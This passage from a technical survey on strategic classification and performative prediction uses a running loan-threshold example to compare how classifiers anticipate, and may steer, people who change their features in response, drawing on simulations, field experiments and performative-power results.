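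Lin and Zrnic's simulations fit this account. In one, the manipulation cost was based on the changes in five features raised to a power of 2, 2.5 or 3, while the fitted model always used 2. The excess risk quickly fell towards zero when the true power was 2, but levelled off above zero when it was 2.5 or 3. Retraining also stopped short of the optimum, and search without a response model improved only slowly.

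This is compatible with the proof that any error in the cost can be disastrous, because Lin and Zrnic's bound depends on the error in the predicted risk, not the error in the cost. When all users start within 0.05 of the cut-off, a small error in the cost changes the predicted risk by half and makes the bound useless, but when users are spread out, as in the loan example, the same error changes few decisions. A learner can therefore judge how much a cost estimate matters by counting the users whose decisions would change across the plausible range of costs.

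*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, by Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), extends the method to several learners who affect one another's data, such as competing banks. It also gives confidence intervals for the fitted response and for the resulting classifier. The classifier's interval is centred on the classifier that would be optimal under the best-fitting response model, so if that model is wrong, more data will narrow the interval around the wrong classifier.

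### Estimating only the gradient

A learner who improves a classifier step by step needs to know only how the data change near the current parameters. In *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) estimate this from past deployments with a method called performative gradient descent. The learner first runs several rounds of ordinary retraining, recording a summary of the data each time, such as the average features in each group. The learner then compares changes in the summary with changes in the parameters to see how the data respond, and uses an assumed formula for the data's distribution to turn this into an estimate of the indirect gradient.

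One of their examples has a single parameter θ, an outcome that averages 0.5 + θ (with one choice of their constants), and a loss equal to the outcome times θ. Retraining by gradient steps stops at θ = −0.5, where the average outcome is 0. Suppose the learner had earlier deployed θ = −0.4 and seen an average outcome of 0.1. The average changed by as much as θ did, so the estimated slope is 1. At θ = −0.5, the direct gradient is zero, but the indirect gradient is θ times the slope, or −0.5. A gradient descent step that includes the indirect gradient therefore moves θ towards the optimum at −0.25.

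This method measures the population as a whole, so in principle it can detect users who give up when a rule becomes stricter, whom individual derivatives miss. But the learner needs at least as many past deployments as there are parameters, or 16 for a linear classifier with the 15 features of the spam data. The learner also needs a smooth formula for the data's distribution, which can't describe users who all stop exactly at a boundary.

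*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) drops the second requirement. It uses a push-forward model, which treats the presented data as the original data shifted by a function that depends on θ. The learner has to know this function but not the distribution of the data. In the simplest case, the function adds the same vector Πθ to everyone's features, where Π is a matrix of response strengths. The indirect gradient is then Πᵀ times the average gradient of the loss with respect to the features.

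Using the function also gives much less noisy estimates. In an example with normally distributed data and ten features, the estimator used by Izzo and colleagues has at least 42 times the variance of the one that uses the function, and still at least 6 times the variance after the best standard correction. The gap widens with more features.

If the learner doesn't know Π, Cyffers and colleagues estimate it by regressing the presented features on the parameters of past classifiers. The estimate starts at zero, so the procedure begins as ordinary retraining. It needs about as many deployments as there are features to produce a usable estimate. They have no proof that the procedure converges, but on artificial data with seven features it did about as well as a learner who knew Π.

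For classification, they assume that only unqualified users move, all by the same vector. If that move never lowers a user's score, the performative risk is convex for standard convex losses, however strongly users respond. This removes the limit on response strength that Miller and colleagues' result requires.

But the assumption poorly describes people who want to pass a threshold. As with the gradient response, someone just below the boundary moves as far as someone who has no hope of reaching it. The function must also be reversible, so that each presented point comes from exactly one original point. Applicants who start at 0.35 and 0.45 and both end up at 0.5 break this condition. The gradient formula needs less prior knowledge than a full response model, but it still needs a realistic one.

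### Costs and knowledge that depend on the learner

Even a well-fitted cost function can go out of date, because the classifier can change the cost of manipulation. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of colleges that made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, while applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. The next year's applicants therefore faced different manipulation costs.

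Their model covers two years. The college knows this year's costs but only a range for next year's, and that range depends on the weights it chooses now. It chooses this year's classifier to minimise this year's loss plus next year's worst-case loss, given that it can choose a new classifier once it sees next year's costs. They compared this college with one that ignores how its weights affect future costs, using real distributions of test scores and activities but simulated responses. The table shows averages per 100 applicants in each year.

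| | Accounts for the link | Ignores the link |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, first year | 26.80 | 25.92 |
| Errors, second year | 7.43 | 23.74 |
| Applicants who change features, both years | 39.50 | 52.17 |
| Of these, qualified | 23.70 | 10.96 |
| Of these, unqualified | 15.74 | 41.10 |

The college that plans ahead makes slightly more errors in the first year and avoids most of the errors in the second. It does so partly by making future changes harder, and more than twice as many qualified applicants have to change their features. Solving the problem exactly took almost five hours. The approximation took about 12 seconds, but its total loss was on average 24.5% above the optimum.

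The benefit of planning ahead depends on knowing how weights affect future manipulation costs. The simulation assumes that giving a feature more weight allows its manipulation cost to fall further the next year, but in the paper's motivating example, test preparation became cheaper after colleges gave tests less weight. A college that got the direction of this effect wrong could make the problem worse by planning ahead.

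A fitted cost may also reflect what users know about the rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* includes a case where the learner announces a range of thresholds but keeps the actual one secret. Cautious users move only if they can reach the strictest threshold in the range. Suppose the bank announces a range of 0.5 to 0.6 but applies 0.5. Applicants aim for 0.6, so only those who start above 0.4 move. Those who start between 0.5 and 0.6 make a change they didn't need.

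The paper proves that this kind of ambiguity has the same effect on decisions as a higher manipulation cost. In the example, applicants who start up to 0.1 below the actual threshold get accepted, instead of up to 0.2. A bank that looked only at who got in would conclude that raising a score costs twice as much as it does. If it then published the exact threshold, it would accept twice as many unqualified applicants as it expected. When users have private beliefs about which rule applies, the learner can't predict their response without further assumptions or a way to find out what they believe.

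### What the learner must vary and record

Fitting a response model works only if the response is identifiable, meaning that enough data of the available kind would single out one response. Data collected under one fixed rule often can't do this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss a simplified setting in which a predictive model affects people only through its predictions. In that setting, the learner can try to predict outcomes from the features and earlier predictions together, then use the fitted relationship to anticipate how new predictions would affect outcomes.

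A fixed model always makes the same prediction for the same features. If a bank charges more interest to applicants with low incomes because it predicts that they will default, its records may not show whether low income or high interest caused the defaults. Adding some randomness to the predictions separates the two effects. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows that the effect of predictions can also be identified without randomness, under additional assumptions.

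People just above and just below a sharp cut-off are usually similar but get different decisions, so comparing them can serve as a natural experiment. The comparison fails when people know the cut-off and can move to it. In the loan example, everyone who presents a score of exactly 0.5 has raised it, and nobody presents a score just below.

In strategic classification, users respond to the published rule, so the learner has to vary the rule, and vary its weights independently. If a bank always raises the weights on income and on open credit lines together, it can't tell which change applicants are responding to. If the rule varies only over time, the learner may confuse the response with the effects of other events, such as a recession, so it is better to use different rules in comparable places at the same time. Lin and Zrnic's theory assumes a freshly drawn classifier for each observation,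 which would be hard to reconcile with publishing one rule for everyone.

For each rule, the learner should record the exact parameters, what it told users and when, and the features they presented. It also needs their original features, or at least the distribution of features before anyone reacted. Methods that treat qualified and unqualified users differently also need true labels, and a bank doesn't normally learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Lending to a small random sample of rejected applicants would provide this information, but some of them would default.

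Summary figures are not enough, even with several rules. Suppose that half of the bank's applicants can raise their scores by 0.4 and the other half can't raise them at all. With a threshold of either 0.5 or 0.7, a fifth of all applicants end up exactly at the threshold, just as when everyone can move by 0.2. A bank that only counts the applicants at the threshold will fit a distance of 0.2, set the threshold at 0.7 and expect no errors, but the error rate will remain at 20%. The full set of presented scores distinguishes the two populations. With a threshold of 0.5, nobody presents a score between 0.3 and 0.5 if everyone can move by 0.2, but a tenth of all applicants do in the mixed population.

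## How real people respond, and what that implies for smoothing

A bank can use a full set of presented scores to estimate how far applicants can move and to test whether they follow the best-response formula at all. If they do, a threshold of 0.5 in the loan example should leave a fifth of all applicants at exactly 0.5 and nobody between 0.3 and 0.5. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove a general version of this in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*. If users know the classifier and respond optimally, either nobody moves or the distribution of presented features has a jump. This holds for any manipulation cost that is continuous and grows with distance.

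The pattern remains under two common ways of loosening the model. When moving is harder for some users than for others, different people move, but they still stop at the threshold, so the spike remains. When users only roughly maximise their gain, some go past the threshold and the spike spreads out, but nobody stops just short of it, because that would take effort without any gain. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that the region just below the threshold must be empty in both cases. This is slightly too strong for the first case, because it assumes that everyone can profitably move at least some minimum distance. The mixed population of applicants described earlier, half of whom can't raise their scores at all, leaves no such gap.

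### Credit scores, restaurant ratings and exams

Real data often lack both the spike and the gap. FICO credit scores run from 300 to 850, and in 2003 lenders commonly required 620 for a prime-rate loan. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that the scores from that year show no jump at 620 and cover the whole range. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, so a restaurant just below a rounding point has a reason to post fake reviews. But an earlier study by Anderson and Magruder found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at those points.

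New York's high school exit exams showed jumps at the pass marks because teachers raised students' scores just enough to pass while grading. The jumps disappeared after reforms in 2012 largely ended this practice.

The exam case suggests that exact best response is a good model when people know the cut-off, can see their score and can change it by precisely the number of points needed. The teachers met all three conditions. Students also knew the cut-off, but they couldn't study for an exact number of extra points. The credit case is weaker evidence, because lenders use different cut-offs and look at other information too, which would blur any spike. We also can't tell from any of these cases how much gaming took place. A smooth distribution can mean that many people respond imprecisely or that hardly anyone responds, and the best threshold may differ between the two.

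### When some users do not respond

Jagadeesan and colleagues also show that a few unresponsive users are enough to keep retraining from settling. In the loan example, every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 was stable as long as the bank broke ties by keeping its current threshold. Suppose one applicant in ten never changes their score. With a threshold of 0.65, the unresponsive applicants who start between 0.5 and 0.65 present their true scores, and the bank can see that they would repay. Nobody else presents a score in that range, so on these data the bank does best to lower its threshold to 0.5. The other applicants then gather at 0.5, and the bank has to start raising the threshold again. If it does so in small steps, it reaches about 0.595. At that point it would make fewer errors by dropping back to 0.5, so it does, and the cycle repeats.

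The general result covers a single feature, where users with higher values are more likely to be qualified. If a randomly chosen share of users, however small, never responds and the rest respond exactly, no stable threshold exists. When one applicant in a hundred never responds, the bank's threshold climbs to almost 0.6 before it falls.

Unresponsive applicants affect the best threshold less than they affect retraining. In the example, the best threshold stays at 0.7 until half of the applicants are unresponsive, and when one in ten is unresponsive, the error rate is only 2%. Assuming exact best response is therefore more reliable for choosing a threshold than for predicting what retraining will do.

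Assuming exact best response can still lead to too strict a threshold. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider all populations in which nobody puts in more effort than acceptance is worth to them and nobody loses acceptance when the threshold falls. Under mild further conditions, and again with one feature, the optimal threshold is highest for the population of exact best responders. They move whenever acceptance is worth the effort, so the learner has to allow for the full distance they are willing to move. The assumption therefore also leads to the highest social burden on qualified users.

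For example, if six in ten applicants don't respond, the best threshold is 0.5, with an error rate of 8%. A bank that expects everyone to respond chooses 0.7 and gets an error rate of 12%. Meeting the higher threshold costs qualified applicants a fifth of the loan's value on average, compared with nothing at 0.5.

Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that a learner shouldn't pick the most burdensome of several plausible models. That seems a fair way to choose when the evidence doesn't settle which model is right, but it doesn't justify ignoring evidence that people do respond exactly, as the New York teachers did.

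### Noisy response

Their alternative is the noisy response model, in which each user slightly misperceives the classifier and then best-responds to what they perceive. If the true parameters are θ, the user presents

Δ(x; θ + η), with η drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The learner still judges everyone by θ. Suppose the bank's threshold is 0.5 and σ is 0.1. Of the applicants who start at 0.45, 31% believe they are already above the threshold and stay put, 19% move but stop short of it, 43% reach or pass it, and 7% think it is out of reach. Under exact best response, all of them would present a score of 0.5.

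Each applicant's behaviour still changes abruptly, but applicants perceive different thresholds. As the bank raises the real threshold, they give up at different points, so the share who have given up grows gradually. Averaging over applicants also removes the spike in presented scores and fills the gap. In the example, scores near 0.55 are about 40% more common among presented scores than among original ones, and scores near 0.33 are about 40% less common.

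Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that moving the parameters from θ to θ' changes the probability of any event in the presented data by at most |θ − θ'|/(2σ). With σ at 0.1, raising the threshold by 0.01 changes that probability by at most five percentage points. Even if some users never respond, this smoothness guarantees at least one locally stable point, where the current data give no reason for a small adjustment.

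The table shows the bank's error rate under each model.

| Threshold | Exact best response | Noisy response, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 14% |

With noisy applicants, the best threshold in this example is 0.5 however small the noise is, the same as if nobody reacted. Half of the applicants perceive a threshold below the real one, so fewer than half of those who start below it get in. Raising the threshold above 0.5 therefore always turns away more people who would repay than people who wouldn't. Jagadeesan and colleagues write that noisy response approximates exact best response as the noise shrinks. This is true of the presented scores but not of the decisions, because the bank still rejects an applicant who narrowly misses the threshold.

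This result depends on users who are mistaken but feel certain. People who knew they might be misreading the rule would probably aim a little higher to be safe, like the cautious users in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*. If most applicants did this, nearly all those able to reach the threshold would pass, and the bank would need a stricter one again. Whether applicants recognize their uncertainty can matter more to the bank than how uncertain they are.

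### A numerical device or a claim about people

Levanon and Rosenfeld's sigmoid also makes responses smooth, but they train with its temperature τ set to 1 and test with it set to 0.2, so τ isn't an estimate of how people behave. The noise level σ does describe how people behave, so a survey or experiment could show that its value is wrong.

Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest estimating σ by asking a random sample of people how they perceive the rule. This would miss other sources of imprecision, such as limited control over one's own score. Their guarantee for a learner who gets σ wrong is also weak. If the learner's estimate is s and there are m features, the error rate exceeds the best possible one by at most

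√( m |σ² − s²| / min(σ², s²) )

With a single feature, overestimating σ by 10% gives a bound of 46 percentage points on the harm. The actual harm can be much smaller, and in the loan example it is zero because 0.5 is the best threshold at any noise level.

The sigmoid can also describe the behaviour of a user who knows that the boundary may be somewhat higher or lower than it seems. For this user, the chance of acceptance rises gradually with the presented score, in an S-shaped curve, and the user weighs that chance against the manipulation cost. Users in the noisy response model are also unsure where the boundary is, but they are unaware of their uncertainty and don't take it into account.

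This reading lets us check whether a temperature is realistic. In the earlier one-feature example, the sigmoid at τ = 1 is as steep at the boundary as it would be for a user whose belief about the boundary's location has a standard deviation of about 1.13. The farthest anyone would move in the original model is 1.41, so this user barely knows where the boundary is. At τ = 0.2 the standard deviation is about 0.23, which is more plausible for a published rule, but at that temperature responses start to jump again.

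The temperature τ can represent users' measured uncertainty about the boundary if users know they are unsure and the learner sets τ to match. The learner must also adjust τ whenever the weights change scale, because otherwise rescaling them would change how sure the simulated users are of where the boundary is.

For users who are certain but mistaken about the classifier, the learner should instead simulate many perturbed classifiers, compute exact responses to each, and average the losses. It then has to estimate the slope from these averages, as the zeroth-order methods do, because the derivatives of the individual losses don't account for users who give up.

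If someone training a classifier believes that users respond exactly, and smooths the modelled responses only to make training possible, the temperature needs no behavioural justification. The choice of temperature then depends on how well the trained classifier performs against unsmoothed responses.

### A field experiment with phone records

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested a response model on people who had money at stake. They built a smartphone app that imitated Kenya's digital lenders, which score applicants by how they use their phones. They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi, who could keep the app for about 16 weeks. Financial regulations ruled out actual loans, so the app paid participants weekly rewards that depended on their phone use.

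Some weeks had no incentives, so the researchers could observe normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered randomly chosen participants a reward for one activity, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent, up to 250 shillings. The researchers used the resulting changes in behaviour to estimate a quadratic manipulation cost for each activity. Texting was by far the easiest to change of the five activities they tabulate. Each US cent of reward per text led to about 25 more texts a week, while each cent per person called during working hours led participants to call only 0.5 more people. People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, with those at the 90th percentile finding it 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th.

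In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings for being classified as a certain type of person, such as a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a standard linear rule or a robust one trained to anticipate their response. They also varied whether participants saw the rule's weights, along with a payment calculator.

These payments rose steadily with the predicted value, without a threshold. The best response is then a version of the gradient response, in which people change each activity by its weight divided by its cost, wherever they start. Although the experiment had no decision boundary, Jagadeesan and colleagues cite it as evidence that people overshoot and undershoot such boundaries.

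The standard rule for income paid 0.625 cents per outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents per outgoing text. With the estimated costs, the model predicts about one more call and 11 fewer texts a week. Participants who could see the rule made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts, with standard errors of 9 and 15. Those who couldn't see it moved opposite to the prediction on both, making 7 fewer calls and sending 14 more texts, with standard errors of 10 and 16. These averages are compatible with the model, but also with no response. The large standard errors may partly reflect how much phone use varies from week to week, so they don't measure σ.

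The payments give clearer results. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in dollars, pooled over rules for income, intelligence and phone activity. The average payment was about $3.

| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Rule secret | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Rule visible, predicted | 4.34 | 3.85 |
| Rule visible, actual | 4.93 | 4.31 |

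When participants could see the rule, the robust version's error was 13% lower than the standard version's. A later revision, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), estimates that disclosure worsens the standard rule's performance by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the robust rule's by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 percentage points).

The robust rule did better even though the response model was often inaccurate. For income alone, the model predicted that disclosure would raise the standard rule's error from $3.55 to $4.66, but the actual figure was $3.87. The robust rule's advantage was 21 cents instead of the predicted 83. Phone use also explained only about 2% of the variation in income, even before anyone had a reason to game the rule.

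The improvement probably came from knowing which activities were easy to change. The robust rule for income cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters and dropped incoming texts altogether. A learner can make that kind of correction without predicting what each person will do, and perhaps without running an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics, research staff and online workers, to predict how participants would respond. The costs implied by their answers were too low, but had a correlation of 0.75 with the estimated costs.

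### Users who misread the weights

The participants in Kenya who couldn't see the rule had to guess what it rewarded. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) found that people also respond poorly to weights they can see. The researchers asked 100 online participants to advise a relative on a college application that an AI system would assess. Each participant saw a bar chart of the weights and had ten hours to divide between parts of the application, such as the résumé and the cover letter. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised that part's score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each further hour by 1.

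The researchers varied the number of features and whether their weights were similar.

| Condition | Participants | Best possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four features, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two features, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four features, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

With unequal weights, the best plan put eight hours into the most important feature. Participants gave it about two hours too few when there were two features, and about four hours too few when there were four features. With four features, 18 of the 24 participants also spent time on the least important one, which should have received none. Some participants favoured the feature with the lowest starting score, even when its weight was no higher than the others'.

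The task was hypothetical and had no threshold, so it measures how people divide their effort but not whether they would bother to make any. Spending some time on everything could also reflect a dislike of leaving a feature untouched. Ebrahimi and colleagues mention this possibility, but mostly explain the results by a distorted view of the weights. They model it with the Prelec function, a curve that psychologists and economists use for the way people misjudge probabilities:

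p(z) = exp( −(−ln z)^γ )

With γ = 1 there is no distortion, and lower values mean more distortion. Ebrahimi and colleagues estimate that γ was at most 0.64 with two unequal features and at most 0.55 with four. At γ = 0.64, people perceive a weight of 0.8 on the first of two features as 0.68, and the remaining 0.2 as 0.32.

It might seem that a learner should welcome users who are bad at gaming. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that this depends on who fails to cross the boundary because of the bias. If they are mostly unqualified, the learner benefits, and if they are mostly qualified, it loses. The exact comparison weights each group by what its acceptance is worth or costs to the learner. (Their proposition prints the two conditions the wrong way round, though the explanation that follows is correct.)

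Both cases appear in the loan example. At a threshold of 0.5, only applicants who won't repay need to move, so misperception cuts the error rate from 20% to 6%. At 0.7, only applicants who will repay can profitably move up to the threshold, and misperception raises the error rate from zero to 14%. Even a bank that knows about the noise can't get below 6%, whereas it could reach zero with exact best responders, because a strict rule works only if qualified users are good at meeting it. Ebrahimi and colleagues also find, in a simulation with two features, that a learner who adjusts optimally to biased users still does worse than with rational ones.

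### Response models with several biases

In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) build a response model from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. The users in this model give losses and effort 2.25 times the weight of gains. They also overrate small chances of acceptance, underrate large ones, and have only a rough idea of where they stand. A learner that ignores this can guard against moves that people don't make, which Lv and colleagues call over-defence, or fail to guard against moves that are larger than expected, which they call under-defence.

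Some of these biases may not require a new model. If the bank's applicants give effort 2.25 times its actual weight, they will raise their scores by at most 0.09 instead of 0.2. The best threshold is then 0.59, and a bank that sets it at 0.7 has an error rate of 11%. But a bank that fitted a manipulation cost to observed behaviour would have found the 0.09 limit without knowing about loss aversion.

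In simulations on six datasets, classifiers trained against rational users lost between 5 and 9 percentage points of accuracy when the users were biased instead. Training against biased users raised accuracy on them by 9 to 13 points. The test users followed the same kind of formula as the training users, so these gains are weak evidence about real people. On three of the datasets, the classifier trained for biased users was also slightly more accurate against rational users, where the classifier trained for rational users should have done best. The differences are small enough to be noise, but the rational baseline may also have been poorly trained.

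Lv and colleagues also used human data from later experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues on job applications and medical treatment. For job applications, the average distance between predicted and actual feature changes fell from 0.297 under the rational model to 0.148 under Lv and colleagues' model, and accuracy rose from 68.4% to 79.8%. For medical treatment, the distance fell from 0.267 to 0.181, and accuracy rose from 71.9% to 78.3%.

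To fit the model to such data, they assume that people choose among a limited set of feasible changes, and that the probability of each option is proportional to exp(kU), where U is its value to the user and k sets how consistently people pick the better options. This is another form of smoothing based on an assumption about behaviour. It also gives the model several parameters that can be fitted to people's actual choices, so it should probably fit better than a fixed rational model. Comparing it with a best-response model that has fitted costs and noise would be a harder test.

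*How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) compares theoretical response models with answers generated by language models, which can't replace data on people. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) describes twelve experiments, with more than 13,000 participants, on how people present themselves when they think AI is assessing them. The researchers also surveyed over 1,400 applicants who had taken a game-based skills test. Those who most strongly suspected an algorithm was involved reported changing their behaviour the most.

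These applicants were reacting to a suspicion that an algorithm was involved, and had no published rule to respond to. Strategic training assumes that nobody has yet adapted the features it starts from. If an employer collected those features while people were assessing applicants, the features may be out of date once applicants hear that an AI system has taken over, whatever weights it uses.

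## When training shapes behaviour instead of only predicting it

A deployed classifier can change how people behave whether or not its training took behaviour into account. For example, job applicants who suspect an algorithm is assessing them can present themselves differently without anyone having planned it. Three claims should therefore be kept separate: the classifier changes what people do, the learner predicts the change, and the learner selects the classifier because of the change, meaning that it would have chosen a different one if people hadn't reacted. Steering, which means lowering the loss by moving people to data that suit the learner, requires the third.

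In the loan example, applicants can profitably raise their scores by up to 0.2. A bank that doesn't account for this sets its threshold at 0.5, and a bank that does sets it at 0.7. In both cases, a fifth of applicants raise their scores, by 0.1 on average, so you can't tell from the amount of change whether the bank was steering applicants.

Whether a bank can predict how applicants will respond doesn't show whether it selected a threshold for its effect on them. A bank could use a response model to predict that a threshold of 0.5 will produce a 20% error rate, set money aside for the defaults, and publish 0.5 anyway. Another bank, with no response model, could try thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in four similar cities and find out whether everyone, including rejected applicants, would have repaid. If it saw error rates of 20%, 10%, 0% and 10% and kept 0.7, it would have selected a threshold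 for its effect on applicants without knowing that they adapt.

### Learning and steering

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, split the performative risk of a classifier θ by comparing it with φ, a classifier that the learner has already deployed:

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [ R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ) ]

Here R(φ, θ) is the loss of θ on the data people produce in response to φ. Lowering it is learning in the ordinary sense. The bracketed term is the change in θ's loss when people switch from responding to φ to responding to θ, and lowering it is steering. In their survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering "two ways to be good at prediction".

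The table applies this to a bank whose current threshold is 0.5.

| New threshold | Errors on current data | Change once applicants react | Errors after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| Just above 0.5 | 0% | almost +20 points | almost 20% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 20% | −20 points | 0% |

A bank that looks only at current data moves its threshold just above 0.5, but the gain disappears when applicants move too. A threshold of 0.7 looks no better than 0.5 on current data, and its whole advantage comes from how applicants react. At 0.6, a tenth of applicants who will repay move up and get in, but so do a tenth who won't, so the two effects cancel and the result is zero.

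The split depends on which classifier is already in use, because the formula describes a switch from one classifier to another. If the bank's current threshold is 0.7, that threshold makes no errors on current data and the bracketed term is zero. Steering can therefore account for all or none of the same rule's gain, depending on which classifier the rule replaces.

### What steering requires

Training can steer people's behaviour only if the objective includes their responses to the classifier. Loss on a fixed set of past cases doesn't fall when people change their behaviour, so minimising it doesn't favour classifiers for the changes those classifiers cause.

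The learner also needs a search that can exploit the response. Backpropagation through a response model can do this, and so can trial deployments like the bank's in four cities. A closed form also works, though it is easier to overlook. The strategic hinge loss, for example, contains only original features and a shift, with no simulated users, but minimising it still selects a classifier for its effect on people. Even with the right objective, a search can fail to exploit the response. When a neural network's simulated users stop exactly at the boundary, for instance, the direct and indirect gradients cancel, so these users contribute nothing to the gradient.

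Training against simulated users can change people's behaviour only after the learner deploys the resulting rule to people who know or guess what it rewards and care about the outcome. In the Kenyan phone experiment, participants who couldn't see the income rule didn't, on average, shift their calls and texts in the direction it rewarded.

Trial deployments have a further difficulty, because people in the trial react too. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider a company that tests a routing app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. Drivers avoid the jams that the app predicts, which changes the traffic. In the worst case, the test drivers' reactions make the predictions look right during the trial, but other drivers' reactions make them wrong after the release. The paper's generalisation bounds depend on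 the share of the sample who changed their behaviour. One example uses German records of job seekers, where a high predicted risk of long unemployment can lead to a place in a training programme. As job centres assign more people to training, the bound on the gap between performance in the sample and in the population grows. A learner that changes people a lot therefore has weaker guarantees about what it has learned from them, although a particular trial may generalise much better than the worst case.

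### How far a learner can move people

Even with all of this in place, a learner can't steer people who have no reason to move. Hardt and colleagues measure the learner's influence by its performative power:

P = max over f of the average of dist(z, z_f)

The average is over users, z is a user's current data, and z_f is what those data would be if the learner deployed classifier f. Whoever applies the definition has to choose the population, the classifiers the learner could deploy, and a measure of distance.

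Suppose the bank's applicants haven't reacted to any rule yet. Any single threshold between 0.2 and 1 would move a fifth of them by 0.1 on average, so the bank's performative power is 0.02. A single threshold has little effect on people who start far below it and none on those who start above it. If the bank could set a personal threshold for each applicant, just under 0.2 above their original score, everyone would move by almost 0.2, or by about 0.18 on average if scores can't exceed 1. Hardt and colleagues prove that full personalisation always gives the learner the greatest power that users' costs allow.

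The starting point also matters. If the threshold is already 0.5, raising it to 0.7 sends one fifth of applicants back to their original scores and brings another fifth up to 0.7. The average change is 0.04, twice as large as before.

Because performative power is a maximum, the effect of any single change gives a lower bound on it. A bank that went from 0.5 to 0.6 would see an average change of 0.03 and could conclude that its power was at least that large, without knowing anything about its applicants' costs. Hardt and colleagues apply this reasoning to an earlier estimate from search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, or 21% of the second slot's click rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later experiments in which consistently ranking the top search result lower could distort its traffic by as much as 66%.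 They estimate that the search engine could influence about 30% of a shopping site's traffic, using assumed figures for how much of that traffic comes from the search engine and from top positions. These figures measure clicks, and a lender would have to vary its own rule to get a comparable number for applicants' features.

### What power is worth to the learner

Low power limits what steering can gain. Let θ_L be the classifier with the lowest loss on data from any earlier deployment, and θ_PO the performative optimum. Hardt and colleagues prove that

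PR(θ_L) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP

where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. No deployment can move people by more than P on average from their current data, so the data from any two deployments differ by at most 2P. The proof compares two such pairs of datasets, which gives the factor of 4. A learner with no power at all loses nothing by training in the ordinary way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to a price taker, a firm too small to affect the market price.

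The loan example shows how much the bound depends on L. The bank's power is only 0.02 when nobody has reacted yet, but steering cuts its error rate from 20% to zero. The bound doesn't rule this out, because no finite L exists for the error rate. A tiny change in a score near the threshold can turn a rejection into an acceptance, so a small average movement can have a large effect. With a smooth loss, the bound can be very loose. For the biased coin, starting from the honest forecast, the bound on the gain from steering is 0.86, while the actual gain is 0.01. Performative power close to zero is therefore good evidence that a learner with a smooth loss has little to gain from steering, but a larger value doesn't show how much the learner would gain.

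Performative power also depends on people's alternatives. Users who have an alternative will accept a cost no greater than the value of acceptance minus the value of the alternative. Hardt and colleagues call this difference the surplus utility and show that performative power is at most twice the surplus times the greatest distance a person can move per unit of cost. The factor of two covers people who have already moved one way and could end up on the other side of their starting point. For the bank, the surplus is 1 and a person can move 0.2 per unit of cost, so the limit is 0.4.

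Suppose another lender offers everyone a loan worth half as much, with no effort required. The surplus falls to 0.5, and applicants will raise their scores by at most 0.1. A single threshold raises scores by 0.005 on average, a quarter of the earlier figure, and the bank's best threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.6. Halving the surplus cuts power by more than half because fewer applicants raise their scores, and those who do raise them by less.

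### Two competing firms

Hardt and colleagues also prove that competition between two firms can reduce each firm's power to zero. Their model has a single feature, and each firm sets one threshold. The firms offer equivalent services, and every user goes to the firm with the lower threshold, choosing at random if the thresholds are equal. A firm considers only thresholds at which it doesn't lose money. Both firms have settled on the same threshold, and neither can do better by changing it alone.

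If a firm raises its threshold in this situation, it loses all its users, who keep responding to its competitor's rule as before. Lowering the threshold would attract everybody but lose money, so the model doesn't allow it. Neither firm therefore has a permitted move that would change anyone's features.

For example, suppose two banks each earn 1 from a loan that is repaid and lose 2 on a default. The proof sets the gain and the loss equal, but in the loan example that would lead both banks to lend to everyone. As long as lending is profitable, each bank can win all the applicants by setting its threshold slightly below the other's. They stop at a threshold of 0.45, where everyone who starts above 0.25 gets a loan, a third of borrowers default, and the banks break even.

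At that threshold, a fifth of applicants still respond to being classified, raising their scores by 0.1 on average. Zero power means only that neither bank can change this by itself. If the two banks colluded, they could steer applicants just as a monopoly does.

The result also depends on users shopping around. Hardt and colleagues consider a market where each user instead picks one of C firms at random and stays there. Each firm's power is then at most a monopolist's power divided by C, so each of two firms may have up to half of a monopolist's power. Applicants who can't compare thresholds before applying, or who pay for each application, are probably closer to this case than to the one where firms have no power.

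### When the learner also sets the costs

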